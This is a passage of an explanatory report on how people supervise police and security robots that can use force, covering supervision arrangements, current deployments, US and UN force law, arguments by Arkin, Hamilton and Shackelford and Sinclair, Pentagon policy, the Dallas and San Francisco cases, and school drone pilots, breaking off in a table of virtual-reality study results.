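# Human supervision of robots that use force: review of recordings, accountability for errors and the limits of oversight

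## What force-equipped robots do today and where people can supervise them

A force-equipped robot is a ground robot or drone that can spray, shock, strike, restrain or shoot a person. Police departments have owned remote-controlled robots for decades, mostly for handling bombs, and have rarely used them as weapons. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot, but officers chose the target and set off the charge. Newer machines have software that can pick out a person, classify what the person is doing and start a response without an operator. Use of force is autonomous when the machine itself selects the person and no human approves that particular use. Some people would allow this and check the record afterwards. Others want a person to decide every time, or want to ban robotic force.

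All of these positions depend on what human supervision can do, which depends on when it happens. People can supervise a robot before, during or after its use of force, and they catch different mistakes at each point. A rule written in advance can stop a robot from spraying shoplifters who run away, but not from mistaking a phone for a knife. Someone watching live might notice the phone. A reviewer sees the recording too late to help the man who was holding it, but a reviewer with a hundred recordings may be the only person who can tell that the robot makes this mistake mainly in the rain.

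### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a robot with a pepper-spray nozzle is patrolling a fenced car park at two in the morning. The first stage is detection, when its thermal camera picks up a warm shape between two cars. The second is identification, when software classifies the shape as a man and the object in his hand as a crowbar, and compares his face with a list of tenants. A loudspeaker warns him to step back, but he walks towards the robot. The third stage is the decision whether law and policy allow spray against this man at this moment, and the fourth is the force itself. The fifth is the report, when the robot saves an event record, meaning the time-stamped sensor data, internal machine states, software version and human commands surrounding that use of force.

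Under remote operation, an operator watches through the robot's cameras and makes every judgement in this sequence, while the robot keeps its balance and may steer around obstacles. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari), a survey of the machines and the law as of about 2023, calls this teleoperation, or "assisted" teleoperation if the robot avoids collisions by itself.

Under prior approval, the robot does more of the work. It detects and identifies the man and may issue the warning, but it must wait for a person to authorise the spray. If that person hesitates or the radio link drops, the robot doesn't spray. Veto supervision reverses this default. The robot signals that it will spray in, say, four seconds, and does so unless a supervisor stops it. It will therefore spray if the supervisor is busy with six other robots, or if the connection fails, unless the designers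 made a lost link cancel the action. The two arrangements can look identical from outside because both can have the same person in front of the same screen.

When after-the-fact review is the only supervision, the robot handles the whole encounter without human involvement. A reviewer later examines the event record and judges whether the use of force was wrongful, meaning that the applicable law or policy forbade it, whether or not anyone was injured. Review can be added to any of the other arrangements, much as departments already review force by their own officers, but there is dispute about whether it is enough by itself.

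The word "autonomous" in a sales brochure doesn't establish how much a robot depends on people. Isaacs and colleagues point out that one robot may need an operator for some tasks, work under supervision for others and patrol with no supervision. For example, a robot can steer itself all night but still need a person for everything said through its loudspeaker.

### The machines in service in late 2026

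Most security robots only watch. The K5, a wheeled patrol robot made by the American company Knightscope, can patrol without a human supervisor, and Cobalt's robots flag events such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. These robots choose where to go and identify what looks unusual, but a guard or officer decides how to respond. An April 2026 commentary in Observer described the same division of work for the robot dogs that guard American data centres and for a Dubai police robot that moves through crowds by itself and sends video to a control centre.

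The security company Undaunted was supplying 134 robot dogs to apartment complexes around Atlanta by late October 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). A resident of one complex explains in FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool'* that at night the cameras raise alerts, a remote team checks them, and the team sends out the dog if it sees something suspicious. Software therefore selects what people look at, and people make nearly every decision after that, including what to say to an intruder and whether to call the police. "There is a person on the other side of every robot," the founder, Bryan Dinner, says in WSB-TV's *Robotic ‘dog’ patrols metro Atlanta, helping stop crime before it happens* (2026). The dogs carry no weapons and do not physically intervene, by Dinner's account in The Blaze's *Robot guard dogs with 'Indian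 accents' are real* (2026), so they are not force-equipped robots. Their use can still lead to people using force. In May, officers confirmed a suspect's identity by talking to the robot's operator and then arrested a 15-year-old, according to WSB-TV's *Robot security helps catch break-in suspect at Atlanta apartments*.

Miami-Dade plans to keep a trained officer behind the wheel of its self-driving patrol car during the pilot. Cardona, in *When the patrol car drives itself*, dates the car's deployment to October 2025. But WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office said in January that the car had made its debut in October and was not yet active in the field. The car reads number plates, raises alerts and streams video, but it cannot pull anyone over or issue a ticket, so deputies do the policing. In a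 later phase, the car would steer and brake itself on fixed routes, and a deputy could take control remotely. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026) reports that police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are exploring something similar.

The purchase that drew the most alarm in the United States also involves an unarmed machine, the four-legged robot Spot. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 28 August 2026) quotes a government notice in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police, says it needs Spot as a "remotely operated robotic capability" for inspection and for assessing hazards. Contract records in Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* later put the order at four robots and accessories for $1.3 million, including an arm for looking on top of closets and bunk beds. ICE says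 that Spot does not replace human judgement, and Boston Dynamics, the manufacturer, forbids customers to weaponise it (NHPR, *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, 2026).

It is unclear how much effect that prohibition would have in the field. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* that if agents used the dogs to corral migrants, the practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, the government's network set-up, and accountability afterwards. The manufacturer could not step in at that moment. In the terms used above, ICE's robots are supervised through remote operation and whatever after-the-fact review the government provides.

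Chinese cities have gone furthest in letting robots deal directly with the public. In Hangzhou, 15 traffic robots from the company SUPCON have worked at intersections since May 2026. According to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the robots spot riders without helmets and issue spoken warnings all day without remote control, so the machine decides who has broken a rule. Traffic police can monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform. The robots have no guns or power of arrest, and human officers remain responsible for enforcement, as Popa (2026) also reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. Robots with similar patrol and warning duties appeared at the Hangzhou Marathon in November, according to Zhang (2026) in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou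 Marathon*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

SUPCON claims more than 170,000 warnings and an accuracy above 95 per cent, figures that Reuters could not verify. If one warning in twenty were wrong, that would be about 8,500 mistaken warnings. This is tolerable when the only penalty is a polite message from a loudspeaker, but the same error rate would be harder to accept if the robot used a net or a spray.

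### Whether anyone permits autonomous use of force

There is no confirmed case of a police or security body permitting autonomous use of force against people, but there is one strong candidate in China.

At a police technology expo in Jiangsu province in September 2026, the company Nexwise showed a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* says the dog is trained to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios, that 30 Chinese cities have bought Nexwise's dogs, and that the regions of Ningxia and Guangxi and the city of Zhuhai use them on the streets. Because a net restrains a person, firing one without human approval would fully count as autonomous use of force. It remains unclear whether police in those cities let the dog fire automatically or require an officer to confirm each shot. Still, the demonstration makes the Observer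 commentary's claim that everywhere "robots observe, humans decide" look too confident.

Police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou have tested a 125-kilogram ball-shaped robot that can spray irritant gas and throw a net, according to PCtipp's *Kugelroboter geht in China auf Verbrecherjagd*, but the article does not state who controls the gas and the net. il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* summarises a scenario published by engineers of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, in which drones, unmanned vehicles and robot dogs break up a riot and detain pre-identified agitators with nets and tasers. The human supervisors stay off site and set the machines' ethical limits in advance, but give no tactical orders. This is a research exercise and has not been deployed, but it shows that a serious security institution has considered doing without both prior approval and the veto.

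### The law a reviewer applies

A reviewer needs a rule for judging an event record. For American police, the main rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars unreasonable seizures. The Supreme Court developed this rule in cases about human officers.

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose from a Memphis officer's shooting of Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to escape. The officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

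*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the test for force of any kind during an arrest or stop. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, had hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Police then handcuffed him, and he suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Court asked whether the officers' conduct was objectively reasonable, given the seriousness of the suspected crime, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to flee. The reviewer must judge from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. The officer's motives, good or bad, do not count, which makes the test easier to apply to robots because the reviewer need not find a state of mind in the machine.

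Some federal appeals courts had judged police use of force only by the moment of danger. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the sill of the car as it began to move, and fired twice, killing him. The lower courts considered only the two seconds or so in which Felix was clinging to the car. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that courts must consider the totality of the circumstances, including what led up to the shooting. For a robot, those circumstances include the route it took and how close it came to the person. If a robot rolls to within a metre of a frightened man and then classifies his raised arm as an attack, a reviewer must also examine the robot's approach.

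International standards are stricter than *Graham*. The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials require force to be necessary and proportionate. A UN congress adopted them in 1990, and they do not bind states as a treaty would. Necessity means that officers try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and use force only if those means are ineffective or show no promise of working. Proportionality means that the force matches the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. The Principles allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. *Graham* does not require an American officer to choose the least forceful option that would have worked. Whether a less forceful option would have worked is central under a necessity rule, which makes force by a robot harder to justify because the robot can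 often back away.

The Fourth Amendment restrains government, so it mostly does not apply to private guards. Ordinary law on assault and self-defence covers them, and courts have already applied it to unattended weapons. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to fire at intruders, because owners may not do through a device what they could not lawfully do in person.

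### What a split-second allowance could mean for a machine

*Graham* also requires reviewers to allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving". In practice, this allowance protects many officers who turn out to have been wrong. It is unsettled whether a robot should get the same allowance. Singh, a police lieutenant, notes in *Humanoids in uniform* that courts have yet to clarify even whether humanoid robots may lawfully take part in enforcement.

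Isaacs and colleagues would give remotely operated robots much less latitude to use force than police officers. Officers are given latitude partly because they are in physical danger and decide under stress and fear. An operator in a control room is in no such danger, and neither is the robot in any sense that matters. The researchers argue that shooting at a police robot hardly justifies force in return, though shooting at an officer may. Self-defence therefore no longer counts as a reason for force, which leaves the defence of other people.

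A shortage of time is harder to dismiss. A man can swing a crowbar at a bystander in half a second, whether a person or a machine is watching, and faster computation does not help much if rain has blurred the camera. Some allowance for real uncertainty seems fair. But a machine's response follows largely from choices that people had months to make: which images to train it on, how sure the software must be before it fires, and whether to fit a spray nozzle at all. If a reviewer excuses the outcome as a split-second judgement, the excuse also covers those earlier decisions. On this view, the better reading of *Graham* limits the allowance to what no one could have settled beforehand.

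Veto supervision complicates this. A supervisor with four seconds to stop a robot is making a rushed judgement under pressure and could honestly claim the allowance, but the designers chose the four-second limit. *Barnes* left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against the officer. A police force that builds time pressure into its equipment would raise a similar question.

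## The case for letting the machine act and reviewing its record afterwards

The case for autonomous use of force starts from the fact that a robot, unlike a police officer, is neither afraid nor at risk of injury. An officer may have to hurt the man in the car park as soon as he swings his crowbar, but if he swings it at a robot, the worst immediate result is damage to the robot. The robot can back away, repeat its warning and keep watching. In that time the man may drop the crowbar, run off or turn out to be a tenant who has locked himself out of his car.

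Suppose the robot eventually sprays him. Its cameras and logs have recorded the encounter from the start, whereas an officer writes a report from memory and, unlike the robot, may lie to protect a career or a partner. Inspectors can read the robot's rules before it goes on patrol, which nobody can do with an officer's temperament. When a reviewer finds a mistake, engineers can send one correction to every robot of that model, while a police force has to retrain its officers one by one.

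Together these points support a bet that robots will wrong some people, but fewer than human officers would, and that the number will fall with each correction. On this view, requiring a person to approve every use of force would delay help when a bystander is in danger, and would bring back the fatigue and prejudice that made people want a machine.

### Arkin's argument from the battlefield

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed much of this reasoning for war. The US Army funded the project after he proposed it in 2006, though *Communications of the ACM* reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots can eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, although he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

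Arkin's first reason is that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, so it does not have to shoot before finding out. He also expects robots to have better sensors, combine information faster, and be free of anger and panic. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this probably played a part. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

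Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

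These numbers are troubling, but they show only that people fall short. The claim that robots would do better is a forecast, and Arkin acknowledges that it depends on solving several open problems. These include turning the laws of war into rules a machine can use, telling combatants from civilians, adjusting the rules after a violation, and making clear who is responsible.

### How the ethical governor works

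Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of one part of the design, the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block a lethal action. An abstract of Arkin's 2007 report, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), lists "post facto suppression" of unethical behaviour among its recommendations. "Post facto" here means after the software has proposed the attack but before anyone is hurt.

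In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside a zone where it may attack. The control software proposes to fire. The governor first turns sensor and map data into true-or-false statements about whether the target is identified, whether it is inside the zone and whether it is near a cultural landmark. Each identification has a certainty, λ, and the drone may not attack a target whose λ is below a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission.

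The governor then compares these statements with two lists of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission orders. Obligations come only from the orders and describe targets the drone must attack. A lethal action can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. At the funeral, the prohibition on attacking near cultural property applies, so the governor blocks the shot and reports that constraint to the planning software.

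If an action passes both lists, the governor checks proportionality. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries different release positions, estimates the deaths and damage from each, and keeps the least harmful position that breaks no prohibition. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. In a second test, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

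Much of this would suit a robot with pepper spray. By default the robot holds back, since it needs a reason to act as well as the absence of a prohibition. A reviewer can also see which constraint allowed or blocked each decision. A department could forbid the robot to spray anyone who is retreating and require it to protect a bystander someone is about to strike. Requirements would be harder to write than prohibitions, because American law mostly specifies when officers may use force and seldom when they must.

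Arkin told Robohub that he believed the framework could extend to service robots, but the civilian application his team was then developing was in health care. In his military design, the governor permits lethal action only while the drone has authorisation and a person has assumed responsibility. Because the governor acts before the drone fires, the design does not support relying on review alone.

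### The few defenders of autonomous police force

In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) start from killings by American police and make a different proposal from Arkin's. They argue that one way to reduce misconduct is to reduce face-to-face encounters, of which they count nearly 54 million in 2020. They point to South Korea, where cameras read the number plates of traffic offenders and the authorities post a notice, so the driver never meets an armed officer at the roadside.

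Hamilton and Shackelford make 25 recommendations, including cameras on every police robot, audits, annual inspections, a reliable way to stop the machine, and trials in place of a ban. They favour unarmed robots that look friendly, and they endorse a prohibition on the use of force, while noting that San Francisco's policy made exceptions. They credit robots with an "inherent technological objectivity" that could improve policing under proper management, but they also warn at length about biased algorithms. They leave open whether police robots should be fully autonomous and whether software could determine when to use a weapon. The law scholar Yana Welinder, whom they name as a supporter of police robots, argued in 2016 that robots could reduce deadly force by police. Her claim is about robots in general, and remote-controlled robots could achieve that reduction.

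The US government has gone further in criticising human judgement, though in the context of war. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* quotes an American official at the United Nations in 2026: "Human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed, even when legally compliant." The official was opposing an international standard that might hold back autonomous weapons. Like Arkin's survey, the remark does not show that a particular machine has better judgement than a person. It also does not cover arrests, where police must usually deal with one identifiable person under much stricter rules than soldiers in battle.

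In policing, the full argument is easier to find in the work of its critics. Kristian (2020), in *Bad Cop, No Robot*, predicts that people will one day want to entrust robots with force because robots follow their programming and do not fear for their lives. Kristian's example is Philando Castile, whom a Minnesota police officer shot dead during a traffic stop in 2016. According to the argument, a robot would not have shot him unless someone had programmed it to. Kristian then rejects the argument, partly because it assumes that the programming is ethically sound and that the machine carries it out without error.

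### Where patience and consistency come from

A robot's owner decides how much damage it should accept before defending itself. Arkin describes robots that a commander could sacrifice without reservation, but a police department may be less willing to sacrifice equipment it cannot easily replace. ICE's order for four Spots and accessories came to about $325,000 per robot. If the robot is armed, the owner has another reason to let it defend itself, since an attacker who overpowers it might take the weapon. Waiting is also harder to justify when people are in danger. If the attacker turns towards a bystander, each second of delay puts a person at risk.

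A remote operator is also physically safe, and can wait as long as an autonomous robot could while the machine takes the blows. Remote-controlled robots also record everything. Fearlessness and full recording are therefore reasons to send a robot instead of an officer, but they do little to show that the robot should decide for itself.

The arguments that do favour autonomy are speed and consistency. Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation builds armed humanoid robots for the military, argues in The Spokesman-Review that human involvement should taper off where a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. Some police encounters meet both conditions. But speed and consistent rules help only if the machine has interpreted the scene correctly. The ethical governor would probably have approved the attack on the funeral if its map had left out the cemetery, because the prohibition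 would not have applied. Likewise, an inspector can read a rule that permits spray against a man raising a knife, but cannot tell from examining a trained neural network everything it will classify as a knife.

Leading AI models still make mistakes of this kind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

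These error rates come from an exam rather than from a patrol robot. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary scenes. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. A robot might use software trained for a narrower job, and could measure distance with a laser instead of judging it from a picture.

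Two other tests suggest that the weakness is not just a result of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) confirmed that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions, without considering how models performed, and still found consistent weaknesses in the models. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 380 failed attempts by three leading models at interactive visual puzzles and found that 152 of them (40 per cent) were caused by misjudging size, distance, pose or what was hidden behind what. A rule on force depends on some of the same judgements, such as whether a man is close enough to hit someone and whether his arm is raised.

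The pattern of errors in the exam may matter more than their number. The top five models each got at least one answer right in every family, so their failures look more like lapses than missing abilities. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), which is not far from the measured average. A robot with such lapses could hold its fire one day and spray someone the next, in nearly the same scene and under the same rules. Engineers would also find these lapses harder to correct than a badly written rule, because there might be no single fault to remove.

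### What the view needs from review

Review comes too late to protect the first person a robot wrongly sprays, but it can protect people later. To do so, the event record must be complete enough to reconstruct the encounter, reviewers must notice the mistake, and someone must then correct it across the whole fleet.

Faults have to be found and corrected quickly. Suppose a hundred robots each face one confrontation a week and wrongly use spray in 1 per cent of them. They would wrongly spray one person a week on average, or about a dozen people if the fault took twelve weeks to find and correct. A department might compensate those people and still defend the system on its overall results. It could hardly do that if the robots carried guns, so the case for reviewing force afterwards is much more plausible when the force rarely does lasting harm.

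Reviewers would also need a fair comparison with human officers, since the case rests on robots doing better. If a department records everything its robots do but relies on officers to report their own actions, the robots may look worse simply because their mistakes are easier to see. Robots may also look better than they are if reviewers open the record only when a robot has used force. They will then miss the times when it should have stepped in, such as when it stood by while a man beat someone with a crowbar.

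## The case for having a person decide each use of force

Supporters of prior approval would let a robot patrol, watch, follow and warn, but they want a named person to judge the individual in front of it and authorise any force. Remote operation also meets this demand, but veto supervision does not, because the robot sprays unless someone stops it.

Supporters of this view think that a decision to hurt someone needs a person who can depart from the instructions when they don't fit. They can still accept Arkin's evidence about soldiers who mistreat civilians, because they don't assume that people are calm or fair.

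### What a person can add

Suppose the man with the crowbar is shouting that his daughter is locked in the car. An operator who hears him and sees a child seat will understand why he has the crowbar and why he ignores the warnings. Engineers who anticipated this case could write a rule for it, and good software might interpret the scene correctly without one. But software that misinterprets the scene may carry on, while a person may sense that something is odd and stop to find out. People often fail at this too. When police stopped Dethorne Graham, his friend told them that Graham was having a diabetic reaction, but they dismissed the explanation.

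A person can also show mercy. An officer who could lawfully spray a drunk nineteen-year-old may decide to wait until he tires of shouting. A department could program its robots to hold back more often, but it would be setting a general policy before knowing anything about him. The drawback is that mercy depends on the officer, who may give one teenager another minute but not the next, and prejudice can influence that choice.

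Talking sometimes makes force unnecessary. Remote staff already talk to intruders through Atlanta's robot dogs, and software can now hold a conversation too. But an operator also has the authority to change the plan. She can call an intruder's sister, agree to wait for a locksmith or let him walk away, even if no policy mentions these options.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. If the operator authorises the spray, an investigator can ask her what she saw and why she thought force was necessary, and knowing this gives her a reason to hesitate. When software decides, responsibility is spread among engineers, managers and a supplier, none of whom considered this man. The argument holds only if the operator makes her own judgement. If she has two seconds, or if automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong) leads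 her to approve whatever the software suggests, she will be blamed for a decision she had little part in making.

### Sinclair's human partner

*Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) turns part of this view into rules for American police. Robots could do some jobs on their own, such as analysing a crime scene while someone present supervises, but they would patrol streets only with a human partner. Sinclair argues for this partly because residents build trust with officers and would find that harder with a machine. He would also ban high-flying surveillance drones from using any force.

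Under the rules on force, the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. A remote-controlled or semi-autonomous robot with a human partner could use force, even deadly force, if a human operator made the decision. A fully autonomous robot could carry pepper spray or a Taser but no firearm.

Sinclair therefore requires a human decision only for lethal force. He thinks courts would probably accept an autonomous robot that used pepper spray while working with an officer, if its sensors and software let it judge a scene at least as well as a patrol officer. He suggests programming the robot to do nothing unless every condition for force is met, and letting its human partner interrupt it, which amounts to veto supervision for pepper spray. He acknowledges that less-lethal weapons sometimes kill, but thinks the weapon's purpose is a workable dividing line. Someone who wants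 a person to decide every use of force would reply that the man in the car park deserves to have someone consider his case even if the spray wears off in an hour.

Sinclair also writes that a remote operator probably has only sight and hearing, while an officer at the scene has all five senses, though cameras and microphones may make the operator's sight and hearing sharper than the officer's. Being safe may let the operator think more carefully, but a more immersive virtual-reality headset could weaken that advantage by making her feel more of the stress of being there. Sinclair cites an opposing argument by the legal writer Alexandra Breshears that distance makes people more likely to use force.

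He proposes that courts look at the quality of the sensors, the delay on the link, how much the operator communicated with the suspect, and how closely she worked with her partner. These tests are useful because an operator can comply with a rule requiring a human decision and still base that decision on a frozen image.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known official wording on this subject comes from the US Department of War. Its Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

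The phrase does not require prior approval, though it sounds as if it does. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon may then select individual targets by itself. The Pentagon often describes its practice as stricter than this. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software.

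The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the department how it would limit the risks if a hurried revision reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. In July, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December.

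Congress may define the phrase itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law on 10 June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut the system down, manual control as a fail-safe, monitoring data for controllers, and records of how the system selected its targets. A robot under veto supervision could meet all of these requirements, because none of them makes a person approve a particular attack.

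Military planners have described a future with less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may accurately describe current practice, but the April guidance concerns future systems.

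A police force that copied the Pentagon's phrase could therefore promise human judgement and still let its robots choose whom to spray. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has a rule closer to policing. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the department bars staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. Restraining someone by force is ordinarily a seizure in American law, so the rule should bar a robot from netting a person without a human decision. But because the rule only bars relying "solely" on AI, an agent could comply by glancing at the output and agreeing. A 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer allow even prohibited uses, provided the officer documents the reasons and the exception breaks no law or government-wide policy.

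### Two decisions about lethal robots

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot dead five Dallas police officers and wounded nine other people. He then barricaded himself and refused to surrender, even after long negotiations. Officers attached a pound of C4 explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, a little over two hours after the gun battle by Sinclair's account. Har and Lauer (2022) note in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that Dallas police were the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot.

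The police chief, David Brown, had asked his officers for a plan and approved the one they proposed. He defended it publicly, saying the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger. Prosecutors took the killing to a Dallas County grand jury, which declined in January 2018 to indict the officers involved. The grand jury met in secret and decided only whether to bring criminal charges, not whether police should use robots in this way.

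The Dallas case comes close to what supporters of human decision-making want. Police knew who Johnson was and what he had done, and they talked to him first. Brown, the police chief, approved the plan and explained it afterwards. The robot made no judgement. The remaining dispute is whether police needed to kill Johnson at that point or could have kept him cornered for longer, since a robot can wait outside a door without risk. Knowing that Brown made the decision makes it easier to question, but doesn't show whether he was right.

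San Francisco tried to write such a decision into policy. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for it, and the city's police department proposed letting officers use remote-controlled ground robots with explosives. On 29 November 2022, the city's elected council, the Board of Supervisors, approved the proposal eight to three. Police could use the robots only when lives were at imminent risk and other measures would not work. Only the chief, an assistant chief or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise the force.

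A week later the board voted to bar lethal use and sent the policy back to a committee, where it could still change. Activists had pressed board members to switch, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). One member, Gordon Mar, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. The policy reserved the decision for three senior officers, so his objection could not have been that a machine would decide. Some opponents, then, find a lethal robot unacceptable even under human control.

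Senior approval also separates the person who authorises force from the person who sees the scene. A deputy chief may have better judgement than the robot's operator but know the situation only through a radio call and a video feed. The two have time to share what they know during a standoff that lasts for hours, but almost none during a school shooting.

### Company pilots at a Florida school

Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, began using the Campus Guardian Angel drone system in the autumn of 2026. *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) describes Florida as the first state to fund and test such drones inside schools. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the plan for Deltona was to install 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, in ballistic boxes in the hallways.

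When school staff press a panic button or use an app, company pilots in Austin, Texas, launch the nearest drones. They steer using the drones' cameras, the school's security cameras and digital maps. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the company aims to launch within 5 seconds of the alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. The drones first use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. If those fail, the pilots can ram the attacker at up to 60 miles per hour (about 27 metres per second).

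The chief executive, Justin Marston, describes the team in Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. One pilot finds the school's police officer and talks to others as they arrive. A threat tracker looks for the person with the gun and follows them. Another member picks the best camera angles and shares them with the team and the police. Four liaisons speak to officers, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. A tactical commander with at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience directs the response. Several of the pilots come from competitive drone racing, according to Blad.

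All this is remote operation, and the people involved have more relevant training than most patrol officers. However, Marston says the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for approval in an emergency, according to a USA Today interview reported by Police1. Since the system exists for emergencies, the exception could cover nearly every real use.

There is a serious argument for that exception. Marston got the idea partly from the slow police response to the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. If the pilots had to wait while a dispatcher found a sheriff's commander and explained the situation, the drones would lose the speed that justifies them. Sheriff's deputies have already trained with the pilots at Deltona, and a police force could instead approve the pilots and their rules in advance. This would give the pilots public authority,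 but the company's team would still decide whom to spray.

### A simulated attack with autonomous robots

The closest experimental evidence on robots and school shooters comes from virtual reality. In 2024, McClurg asked men from a university to play a gunman in a replica of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 shooting (*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, 2025). Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and staff as possible. The analysis covers 150 participants, about 30 in each of five conditions.

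In four of the conditions, one robot on each floor worked without a human operator and tried to get in the gunman's way. An "aggressive" robot raced to where software predicted he would be in five seconds, while a "passive" one followed five metres away. Some robots only moved, some also used flashing lights and a siren, and others used lights, a siren and smoke.

| Condition | Average victims | Change from no robot |
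|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.23 | – |
| Aggressive, presence only | 32.10 | −8.9% |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.23 | −17.0% |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.80 | −29.6% |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.83 | −46.6% |

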